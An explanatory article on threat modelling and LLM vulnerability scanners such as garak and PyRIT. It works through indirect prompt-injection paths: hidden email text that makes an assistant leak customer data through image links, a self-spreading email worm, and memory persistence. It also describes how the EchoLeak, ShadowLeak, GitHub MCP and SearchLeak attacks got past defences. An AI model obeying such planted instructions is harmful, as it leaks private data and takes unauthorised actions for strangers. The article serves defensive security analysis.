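# Threat Modelling and Scanner Coverage for LLM Applications

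## What do a threat model and a scanner each do?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM application combines an LLM with prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and a user interface to do work such as answering customers or sorting mail. Threat modelling and automated scanning are two common ways to find out what an attacker could do to such an application. A threat model is a record of what a system does, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it and how the team checked. A scanner is a program that sends attack inputs to a model or application and automatically judges the responses. A team has to study its system to write a threat model, but it can run a scanner without doing so because the attacks come ready-made.

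### The parts of an LLM application

The application starts every conversation with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's message follows. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a shared drive, a database or the web for passages relevant to the user's question and paste them into the prompt. The model can then answer from material that it never saw in training. An application with memory saves notes during one session and pastes them into the prompt of a later one. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this assembly of the prompt as a security boundary, because the application makes an assumption about who wrote each retrieved or stored passage.

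A model on its own only produces text. As a result, the chatbot lists the steps and the user carries them out by hand, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. With tools, the user no longer has to carry out the steps. A tool is a function that the model can have the application run, such as sending an email or reading a record. The model's output names the tool and its arguments, the application runs the function under some identity and set of credentials, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The tool can do whatever that identity is allowed to do, which may be much more than the task requires. An agent is an application that repeats this cycle, with the model selecting one tool after another until the task is finished, often with no person looking at the steps in between.

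Developers used to write each of these connections by hand. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that the Model Context Protocol documentation likens to a USB-C port for AI applications. The LLM application is the host, a connector inside it is the client, and the service that offers data or tools is the server. The exchange runs as follows:

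1. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and an input format for each.
2. The model selects a tool on the basis of those descriptions and the conversation so far.
3. The client sends the call, the server runs the function and returns the result, and the client hands the result to the model.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without the user naming them. It recommends that developers keep a person in the loop who can refuse a call, but the protocol does not require this. The list of tools may also change over time and may differ with the credentials sent with the request, so two employees using the same assistant may have different tools behind it. The protocol is widely used. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half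 a billion downloads a month across its main development kits, though downloads are a loose measure of use because one project can fetch the same package many times.

### One stream of text

The system prompt, user's question, retrieved documents, notes from memory and tool results all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. A developer can label a document as data, but the label is also made of tokens, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the labelled text differently.

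Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field, and a poorly written application pastes it into a query, which the database runs. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so that a value can never run as a command. Telephone networks had a similar problem earlier, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Callers could whistle control signals down the line until the phone companies moved those signals to a channel that callers could not reach. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no such separate channel, because the model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts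 the next token.

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is the attack that exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in content that the model later reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in their CV telling the system to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. The candidate has no account on the system and never sees its interface.

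*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Most earlier discussion had assumed that the person writing the prompt was the attacker, which confined much of the damage to the attacker's own session. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant, mainly on GPT-4, that could search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, read an address book and keep notes in memory. In one demonstration, instructions in an incoming email led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and send them the same message, which would then act on any similar assistant that received it. In another, the injected text had the assistant save part of the attack in its memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user had it reread its notes, which restarted the attack.

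They also tried Bing Chat, then Microsoft's live search assistant. Its filter ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions), but similar text worked when it came from a web page open in the browser. Their attack on a code-completion tool was less successful, and was much less effective in larger programs. These tests show that the attacks were possible, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed. The mock assistant also worked only on content that the researchers had prepared, and the models of early 2023 are long out of date.

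The argument has held up better than the demonstrations because it depends on how the model receives text and hardly at all on which model it is. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, still calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". David C is slightly more guarded. He says it may never be possible to eliminate the flaw as parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, though developers can make attacks less likely to work by marking external content or training models to prioritise instructions. He proposes treating the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on their behalf. On that view, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Estimating that outcome requires knowing what the application connects the model to, which a team records in a threat model.

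### The threat model

A threat, in this usage, is something that could happen and would cause harm. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* offers as an example that anyone can connect to an interface and run commands without logging in. (Some security people also use the word for the attacker.) Most current methods organise the work around four questions, which Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, sets out in this wording:

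1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack is particular about the phrasing. "Working on" limits the analysis to what the team is changing now, whereas "building" could lead the team to re-examine the whole system every time. In answer to the third question, a team may fix the problem, remove the feature, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. The fourth was originally a fairly mechanical check on whether the team had a diagram, had found some threats and had dealt with them. Shostack later widened it to include whether the exercise was worth the effort. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens it to a "good enough" job, which suits beginners.

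Teams often answer the opening question with a data flow diagram. A basic diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows between them. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) diagrammed a real system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. The diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Only three of the processes used an LLM.

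On such a diagram, the team marks trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. A web application has one between the visitor's browser and the server. An LLM application also has one wherever outside text enters the prompt. People sometimes leave these boundaries out. Shostack describes a student in one of his courses who thought an LLM-drawn diagram was "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

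For the question of what can go wrong, the best-known aid is STRIDE, a mnemonic that threat modellers have used for more than 25 years. It names six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing**: someone passes as another person or system.
- **Tampering**: someone alters data or code without authority.
- **Repudiation**: someone denies an action, and no record can settle the matter.
- **Information disclosure**: data reaches someone who has no right to it.
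- **Denial of service**: someone makes the system unavailable or uselessly slow.
- **Elevation of privilege**: someone gains the power to do things that the system should not allow them.

The analyst goes through the diagram element by element and considers which of the six STRIDE categories apply. For a data store, for example, the analyst considers information disclosure. An indirect injection that leads to a payment would count as elevation of privilege, because a stranger has triggered an action that only staff should be able to start. But STRIDE has no entry for the injection itself, and it predates LLMs by decades. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues consider it insufficient for the risks that generative AI adds. Shostack keeps it for the system as a whole and supplies a separate list of prompts for the LLM part. He sees no need to extend the diagrams, while some newer methods add symbols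 for prompts and pre-trained models. The choice of notation probably matters less than whether the diagram matches the system as it runs, which Microsoft's guidance requires.

Threat modelling does not involve attacking the application, so a threat model can include threats the application would withstand and omit threats that nobody involved thought of.

### The scanner

A scanner sends attacks to a model or application. A typical example is garak, an open-source scanner that Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled on Nmap, a program that discovers the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. Garak has four primary components: generators, probes, buffs and detectors. A generator connects the scanner to the model or application under test. A probe produces attack inputs of one kind, such as requests to write malware or instructions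 disguised in an unusual character encoding, and may send thousands of them in a run. The set of probes that a scanner ships with is its probe catalogue. A buff varies the attack inputs before they are sent, for example by paraphrasing them. A detector decides whether an attack succeeded. Some detectors search the response for a telltale string, such as "successfully jailbroken", and others use a machine-learning classifier, for example to recognise toxic language. At the end of a run, the scanner reports how often each probe succeeded. This gives a team a record of how the system responded to actual inputs, which a threat model cannot provide.

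Garak can scan a bare model or a complete application, because it can connect to anything that takes text and returns text. It is harder to define failure in a way that fits every target. For example, an application may be right to give a customer's home address to a delivery clerk, but giving it to a stranger would be a breach. Derczynski and colleagues accept this and hold that something is an attack only in relation to what the application's builder intended. A detector that looks for known strings cannot take those intentions into account unless someone writes them into it.

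### An example: the office assistant

The following assistant is an invention, made up to give the argument something definite to work on, though its abilities are close to those of the mock assistant that Greshake and colleagues built. A company gives its staff an LLM application that helps with correspondence and customer accounts. It has four entry points, places where someone can put content that the model will read:

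- the chat window, where employees type
- inbound email with its attachments, which anyone who knows the address can send
- documents on the shared drive, open to everyone with permission to edit there
- web pages that the assistant fetches, whose authors may be anyone at all

It also has four ways to affect the outside world: it can send email, fetch a URL, issue a credit to a customer's account, and show replies that load remote images. Loading a remote image can carry information out, because the employee's browser has to request the image from the server that holds it, and the image's address can have other text attached. Fetching a URL can carry information out in the same way, so that tool is both an entry point and an exit. The assistant's tools run under a service account (an identity that belongs to the software and not to any employee), which can read every customer's record regardless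 of who is using the assistant.

An attack path is a route from an entry point, through the model, to an action or disclosure that causes harm. For example, an attacker who never opens the chat window could send an email that looks like a routine complaint but contains an instruction in white text on a white background. The instruction tells the model to look up another customer and put their details in the address of an image. An employee, as part of their normal work, asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. If the model follows the hidden instruction, its reply includes a small image, and loading that image records the other customer's details in the log of the attacker's server.

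Suppose the company runs every probe in a scanner's catalogue against the assistant through the chat window. How much of the assistant has the scanner tested?

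## What does a scanner's pass rate show?

The company's scan of the office assistant would produce a list of pass rates, one for each pairing of a probe with a detector. A pass rate is the percentage of scored responses in which the detector found no successful attack, so a pass rate of 84% means an attack success rate of 16%. What a reader can conclude about the assistant from a pass rate depends on the choices made at each step of the scan.

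### One scan from start to finish

The operator first connects garak to a target, which for the company could be the model alone or the interface behind the assistant's chat window. Garak can reach that interface through a general-purpose web connector. A scan through the interface includes whatever the application does with a typed message, while a scan of the model alone leaves out the system prompt, the document search and any filters.

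Next, the operator picks probes. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted 33 probe categories in garak, usually with one to five probes in each. Even a run of "everything" usually leaves some tests out. The module for direct prompt injection implements part of a published attack collection, and by default it sends only some of those attacks because sending them all would take thousands of requests, according to garak's reference documentation. Several other probes have a full version and a lightweight one, and the full version is off by default.

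Garak then sends each prompt several times. Language models usually choose their next token partly at random, and garak's *FAQ* warns that a single test isn't very informative. A detector labels each response a hit (the attack worked) or a pass, and garak divides the passes by the total to get the pass rate. The log keeps the model's settings and every prompt, response and score, so an auditor can reread the responses behind a surprising pass rate.

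AVID (2026), an open archive of AI vulnerabilities, includes a garak run against Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from Moonshot AI. The probe tested for latent injection, garak's term for instructions buried in a longer text. The model passed 215 times out of 256, or 84%.

According to garak's reference documentation, this probe builds its prompts from a template that combines an innocent request, such as one for a summary, with a few paragraphs of facts about the Eiffel Tower. The template also includes, among the paragraphs, an instruction to print a particular sentence, such as a false claim that the tower burned down in 2029. The detector records a hit if that sentence appears in the response.

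Garak sends all of this to the target as one message, rather than saving a document to a shared drive or sending an email for a retrieval system to find. The 16% is therefore evidence of how the model responds to a planted instruction already in its prompt. It does not show whether the office assistant's search would retrieve a poisoned document, or whether a filter would first strip hidden text from an email. If the company runs this probe through the chat window, the planted text arrives inside the employee's own message, which the application may well trust more than a stranger's email.

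One string the probe tries to plant is a link to a remote image, which resembles the attack path described for the office assistant. But the detector only checks whether the response contains the link. A hit would not show that a browser had loaded the image, and the link would carry no customer details because the probe never prompts the model to look any up.

### One attempt or many

A pass rate pooled over all responses can make an attack look less serious than it is. garak's *Reporting* gives the example of a jailbreak that works on one response in five, a pooled success rate of 20%. The tool now also reports hit@k, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k attempts. If every prompt works once in five attempts, hit@5 is 100%. Hit@k is the better guide when an attacker can keep trying, for example by repeatedly emailing the office assistant.

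If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case from the jailbreaking literature in which researchers took 392 responses to each prompt. With that many attempts, a prompt that works only 1% of the time would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

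They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B Chat 160 prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, with no jailbreak added. The earlier study had reported success on 31% of the prompts with one response each. With 50 responses per prompt and a high randomness setting, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the earlier study, the best purpose-built jailbreak had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable. A success rate means little without the number of attempts per prompt.

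### Fixed prompts and live attackers

Most of garak's probes send prompts that someone wrote in advance. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan can make an audit brittle and covers only a limited part of what a model might receive. They partly addressed this with a probe that attacks using a small model trained on conversations in which other models had gone wrong. The probe drew toxic text from every model they tried, though at very different rates (26.7% of responses for one open model and 2.9% for GPT-4).

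PyRIT, a framework from Microsoft's AI red team, makes the live attacker its main method. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, describe its multi-turn attack as a loop:

1. The operator gives an attacker model a goal, such as getting the target to write a program that records keystrokes.
2. The attacker model writes a message, and the target responds.
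3. An evaluator model decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether the conversation should continue.
4. If it continues, the attacker model writes its next message in light of the response.

The operator can edit the instructions of both the attacker and the evaluator, and can write an opening prompt by hand and have PyRIT vary it. PyRIT no longer handles only text. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists audio, images, video and file conversions among PyRIT's formats.

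An attacker model can follow up on a refusal, which a fixed prompt cannot do. But the operator has to put a good deal of work into its instructions, and each attempt takes more model calls. Two runs will also seldom send the same messages, which makes it harder for a team to tell whether its application got worse between March and April.

### Four scanners and one model

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran the first hands-on comparison of these tools. The models and software versions they used are now outdated. They tested four open-source scanners (garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval) against four models (Command-R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o). The scanners sent about 5,000 prompts in total. To check the scanners' evaluators, the team labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand.

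They sorted some 35 kinds of attack into five groups so that the scanners could be compared at all. All four scanners had attacks in the jailbreak group, with these results for GPT-4o:

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 16.8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.78% | 3.1% |

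Every row is for the same model, GPT-4o, but a buyer who saw only the first row would probably think it was easy to jailbreak, and one who saw only the last would think it was fairly safe.

Errors by the evaluators explain only part of the spread. Lowering garak's figure and raising PyRIT's by their full error margins still leaves 38% and 18%. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the rest. Garak's jailbreaks came mostly from published research, which had already shown that they worked on some model. CyberSecEval's were attempts to extract sensitive information. PyRIT used a model to write its attacks, while Giskard tailored its attacks to a description of the target and a list of requirements. The scanners also used different criteria for success. Brokman and colleagues labelled these sets "jailbreak" afterwards so that they could compare them.

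Even a single scanner can give very different figures for one model. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 45% of the time, five times the rate of its jailbreak group, but the 45% figure is based on only 20 prompts.

Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak's attacks were of the highest quality because they succeeded most often. This is hard to accept because they measured success with each scanner's own evaluator, so a high rate could come from a strong attack or a lenient evaluator. Some of their margins also look odd. The margin for PyRIT's jailbreaks on Command-R is 0.01%, which may be a fraction misprinted as a percentage.

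The hand labels are the more durable part of the study. They show that every scanner's evaluator made mistakes, and in the worst case garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%. The evaluators built on language models, in PyRIT and Giskard, were the most reliable overall. One string-based evaluator took the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had just agreed to write unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because it expected a colon after a name. An evaluator model recognised harmful content in a response but still scored it as safe because another part of the response contained a refusal.

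The five groups were jailbreaks, gradient-based attacks (which use a model's internals to search for strings that defeat it), biased or harmful continuations of a text, insecure or malicious code, and multi-turn attacks. None of these groups is tool misuse, so a team could have run all four scanners in full and still had no evidence on whether an injected email could make its assistant issue a credit.

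### When the detector is wrong

Suppose a scanner makes 1,000 attempts and 200 of them succeed. If its detector misses 37% of the successes and never raises a false alarm, the report shows 126 successes. The reported attack success rate is then 12.6% instead of 20%, and the reported pass rate is 87.4% instead of 80%.

Real detectors also raise false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation for the case of one response per prompt. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the detector catches and FPR the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected reported rate is

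$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In the example, TPR is 0.63 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A false-alarm rate of 9.25% would add 74 false hits from the 800 failed attempts, and the report would show exactly 200 successes. The total would be right, but the list would include those 74 false hits and omit 74 real successes. A developer fixing the listed hits would waste over a third of the work.

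A detector's overall accuracy isn't enough to correct for this. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail on 50% of attacks, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the expected reported failure rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

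*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), from the same Fujitsu research group as the 2024 comparison, re-examined the problem in a much later version of garak. In that version, 82% of the built-in evaluators still used rules such as string matching. The researchers ran 25 attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, then scored the same responses twice, once with garak's default evaluators and once with a language model using a general rubric. The two scores differed for more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and for more than half of responses in six. Changing the evaluator could raise or lower reported scores by as much as 33%.

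In the category called "misleading", the two evaluators disagreed on 97% of responses. Two evaluators guessing at random would disagree about half the time, so 97% looks more like opposite definitions of success than careless scoring. Because disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, Erez and colleagues had a third model check the responses in the unstable categories. Replacing the default evaluators in those categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Accuracy here means agreement with the third model, though the team checked that model against human labels.

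The study compares evaluators within one scanner and does not repeat the four-way comparison of 2024. Together, the two studies suggest that garak's evaluators remained a weak point even as the rest of the software changed considerably.

The developers of garak now measure the detectors themselves. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes tests against responses labelled by people and by language models. The tests give each detector a precision (the share of its hits that are real) and a recall (the share of real hits that it finds), which a score called F1 combines as

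$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

garak rates a detector "excellent" if it scores above 0.8 and "good" if it scores above 0.6. A detector that missed 37% of successful attacks but raised no false alarms would score 0.77 and be rated "good". The label therefore isn't much use to a team that cares about missed attacks. Such a team should look at recall.

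Garak prints a confidence interval beside the success rate. If the developers have tested the detector, garak widens or shifts the interval to account for the detector's errors. But they haven't tested every detector, and the calculation treats an untested one as error-free, so a narrow interval may mean only that the scan was large.

### Which scores can be compared?

Garak's FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate on a probe is better than a lower one, but scores from different probes have no common scale, and the FAQ says they can't be meaningfully compared. A team that gets 95% on malware requests and 84% on latent injection cannot conclude that latent injection is its bigger problem, because the latent injection prompts may be harder or the detector stricter. An average of the two scores would have no clear meaning. Derczynski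 and colleagues also call it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, since each operator configures the run differently.

Garak has since added relative scores, which get round some of this. garak's *Calibration* explains that the developers run each probe on a set of recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from any provider. The target's Z-score is how many standard deviations its pass rate is above or below the average for that set. A target that scores +1 on one probe and −1 on another did better than its peers on the first and worse on the second. It is not necessarily safe on the first, because, as the documentation points out, a model can get a great Z-score with a low pass rate if the other models did badly too.

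The comparison set also changes over time to stay recent. An application's relative score could drop between two scans because newer models had joined the set, even if the application had not changed.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even a perfect detector can only judge the attacks that the scanner sends. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether defences that score well on a fixed set of attacks also stop attackers who adapt. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attackers, both automated and human, used the result of each attempt to adapt the next one to the defence. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. Two of the defences let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test set but more than 95%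 of the adaptive ones.

People were still better than the programs at breaking the defences. More than 500 took part in an online competition to do so. On a selection of the tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These rates do not forecast results for the office assistant, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in some tests, a running score from the defence. A stranger who emails a company has neither, though patience and a copy of a similar product could partly make up for that. The study also tested defences, not scanners. Still, the gap between 1% and 95% is directly relevant to any catalogue of fixed probes. Garak's probes are public, so the developers of a model or a filter can train against them, deliberately or not. A high pass rate may then show only that the defence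 recognises old attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust and can at most show that a strong attempt failed to break it.

### What a probe catalogue is good for

A hit is much better evidence than a pass. The log contains the prompt and the response, so a developer can read both and decide whether the response would matter in this application. If it would, the scan has found a real problem, even if the reported percentage is imprecise. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism because an example of bad behaviour is valuable even without a success rate.

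Scanners also find such examples with little effort. A small team without a language model specialist can send thousands of known attacks that it would otherwise have to collect from papers and forums. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chip company NVIDIA, which runs the garak project, as saying that it uses the scanner as a "highest-priority assessment" of its models before release, and that the tool covers far more scenarios than manual testing could. The same evaluation gave NVIDIA no credit for garak under open-ended red teaming by outsiders, because a catalogue of known weaknesses does not replace experts who look for new ones. Both judgements seem right, because it is careless to skip known attacks but wrong to assume that there are no others.

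Fixed prompts allow a test to be repeated exactly. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) reports results from running the same 35 probes on each model, with three responses per prompt and 210 model-probe pairs in total. A team can likewise run the same probes on two versions of one application. This regression check is probably the best routine use of a pass rate, because keeping the probe, detector and number of attempts the same removes many of the problems with comparing scores.

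Suppose the company replaces the model behind the office assistant and reruns a probe on which the old version passed 215 of 256 attempts, or 84%. If the attempts were independent, sampling alone could move that rate by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. The true range is wider because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. The team therefore needn't worry about a fall to 82%, but should check the log if the rate falls to 70%. Either way, the team should read a sample of responses, because the new model may refuse in words that the detector doesn't recognise.

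The check covers only what the probes test through the connection they use. Derczynski and colleagues state that garak does not cover weaknesses in the wider system, such as code execution or poor access controls, although a newer agent probe and context-aware scanning extend its coverage. If the company keeps the model but gives the assistant a new tool that can change a customer's bank details, the same latent-injection probe would probably return about the same pass rate, because its prompts don't mention bank details and its detector doesn't check tool calls.

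## Why does the same model carry different risks in different applications?

A tool for changing bank details would leave the office assistant's model exactly as it was, yet a stranger's email could now do more damage. An injection causes harm when three conditions hold at once:

1. The attacker can write somewhere that the model will read.
2. The model acts on what the attacker wrote.
3. By acting, the model reaches data or triggers an action that the attacker could not have reached alone.

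Whether the model acts on planted text depends mostly on the model and partly on the system prompt and any filters. How the developers connected the model determines who can write to it and what it can reach.

### The confused deputy

The idea that a program can lend its privileges to the wrong person long predates LLMs. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in the directory that held the statistics file. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output.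 The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had permission to modify the billing file, but its user did not. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both its user and the company, and had no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. He also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission, without anyone editing the code. Adding the bank-details tool would create much the same problem for the office assistant, even with the same model.

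Tymshare's first repair was a new system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. This wouldn't work well for a model, which David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy", because it can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and knowing the billing file's name wouldn't let anyone write to it.

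The office assistant's access could be similarly limited. When an employee opens a complaint, the application could give the assistant's tools access only to that customer's record. An injected instruction to look up a different customer would then fail even if the model tried to follow it. The protection weakens when the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, because that task may need many records. It also doesn't stop a customer who wants an undeserved credit on their own account.

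### One injection in three applications

Imagine a model that always follows a certain hidden instruction, and put it in three applications.

One application is a chat page without tools, document search or memory. Only the user can add text to the prompt, so an attacker has to get the user to paste something in, such as an email to translate. If the email contains a hidden instruction, the reply may include a false translation or a link to a scam. The user may be harmed by trusting it, but the model cannot access anyone else's data. Only the conversation itself could leak, if the page loads remote images.

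A document assistant that searches a shared drive and answers questions about what it finds may have no tool that can change anything. Anyone who can edit a document on the drive can still plant an instruction for the model, which can read whatever the search can open. Suppose a junior employee plants one, and the head of personnel later asks a question that retrieves the document. The model may pull salary figures into its reply. The head of personnel is allowed to see those figures, but they leak if the reply puts them in the address of a remote image that the browser loads or a link that the reader clicks. Developers who call such an assistant "read-only" are describing its tools, and may overlook the page that displays its answers.

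The third application is the office assistant, where a stranger's email can trigger an action. A customer could write a complaint with a hidden instruction to credit their own account with €500. If the model complies, the company loses money even though no private data has leaked.

A latent-injection probe sent to the model's own endpoint (the address where the provider's servers accept prompts) would return the same result for all three applications.

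### Documented leaks

Researchers have found paths like these in widely used products. The best documented is EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email employees who do. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that closely resembles the one on the office assistant. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. Later, an employee asks Copilot about something else, and the search retrieves the email along with internal material. The model puts sensitive details from that material in the address of an image, and the employee's browser requests the image.

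Microsoft had put several defences in the way, and the researchers got round each of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions. The email read like ordinary instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. It failed to recognise one of the ways to write a link.
- A browser policy allowed images only from approved domains. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so it could relay the data to the attacker.

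The attackers also needed the search to return their email, so they wrote it to match many questions an employee might ask. Ravia believes that no setting available to a customer's administrators could have stopped the attack.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that the researchers reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both sides published in June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. It registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 (a CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability) and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

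EchoLeak was new in that the victim didn't have to click anything. Ravia, whose company was selling protection against such attacks, also calls it the first practical attack on an LLM application that criminals could use, which is too strong. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot leak, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link that the victim had to click.

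A related attack, ShadowLeak, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to compile reports, when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address with that data attached. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the agent made this request from the provider's servers. A company monitoring its employees' browsers and laptops might therefore have missed it. The flaw was reported in June 2025 and fixed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims.

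The GitHub case involved no software bug that could be fixed. GitHub stores code in public and private repositories, and its MCP server lets an assistant work on them. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an attacker could take over a user's agent through a malicious issue, a bug report or request that outsiders can file on a public repository. Because the server acts through the user's own account, it can also read that user's private repositories (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*). The agent could then leak private material by copying it into a pull request, a proposed change to the code.

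DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers who found the vulnerability consider it an architectural problem. Developers can avoid it by checking each action before they approve it, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow". Using a credential that only gives access to the current repository would be a more reliable fix, because it doesn't depend on users checking each action.

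In June 2026, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that researchers at Varonis Threat Labs had chained three bugs in Copilot's Enterprise Search into an attack they named SearchLeak. The attack began with a link to a real microsoft.com address, which filters for suspicious domains were unlikely to stop. One click could have sent out emails, calendar details and indexed files. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and mitigated it. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* adds that Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale, although its numerical score was only 6.5. The National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, the same score as EchoLeak.

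A probe sent straight to the model could have reproduced only part of each attack. For EchoLeak, it could have tested whether the model followed business-like instructions in a prompt, but not whether the search would retrieve the email, the link filter had a gap or a Teams service would pass the data on. For ShadowLeak and GitHub, a probe could have included the text of the email or the issue. But a model with no inbox or repository attached has no private data to fetch, so its answer would show at most that it would try to fetch some. SearchLeak began with a click on a link to the search product, a step that a direct probe skips.

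In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists more than a dozen products affected by such leaks since April 2023. He says vendors mostly fixed them by blocking the route the data took out, and usually did so promptly. The Copilot fixes of 2024 and 2025, however, took about five and four months respectively. Blocking one route out doesn't change the attacker's way in or the assistant's access to data, which may partly explain why researchers found a new way to get data out of Copilot in each of three successive years.

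### Two rules about combinations of access

Willison's article proposes a test that needs no scanner. He calls three abilities the "lethal trifecta" when a single agent has all of them:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

When an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content to make the agent collect the private data and transmit it. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely, because a vendor can secure its own product but can't control what a user connects to it. An ordinary email tool can supply both the private data and the untrusted content, and any tool that makes web requests can send the data out.

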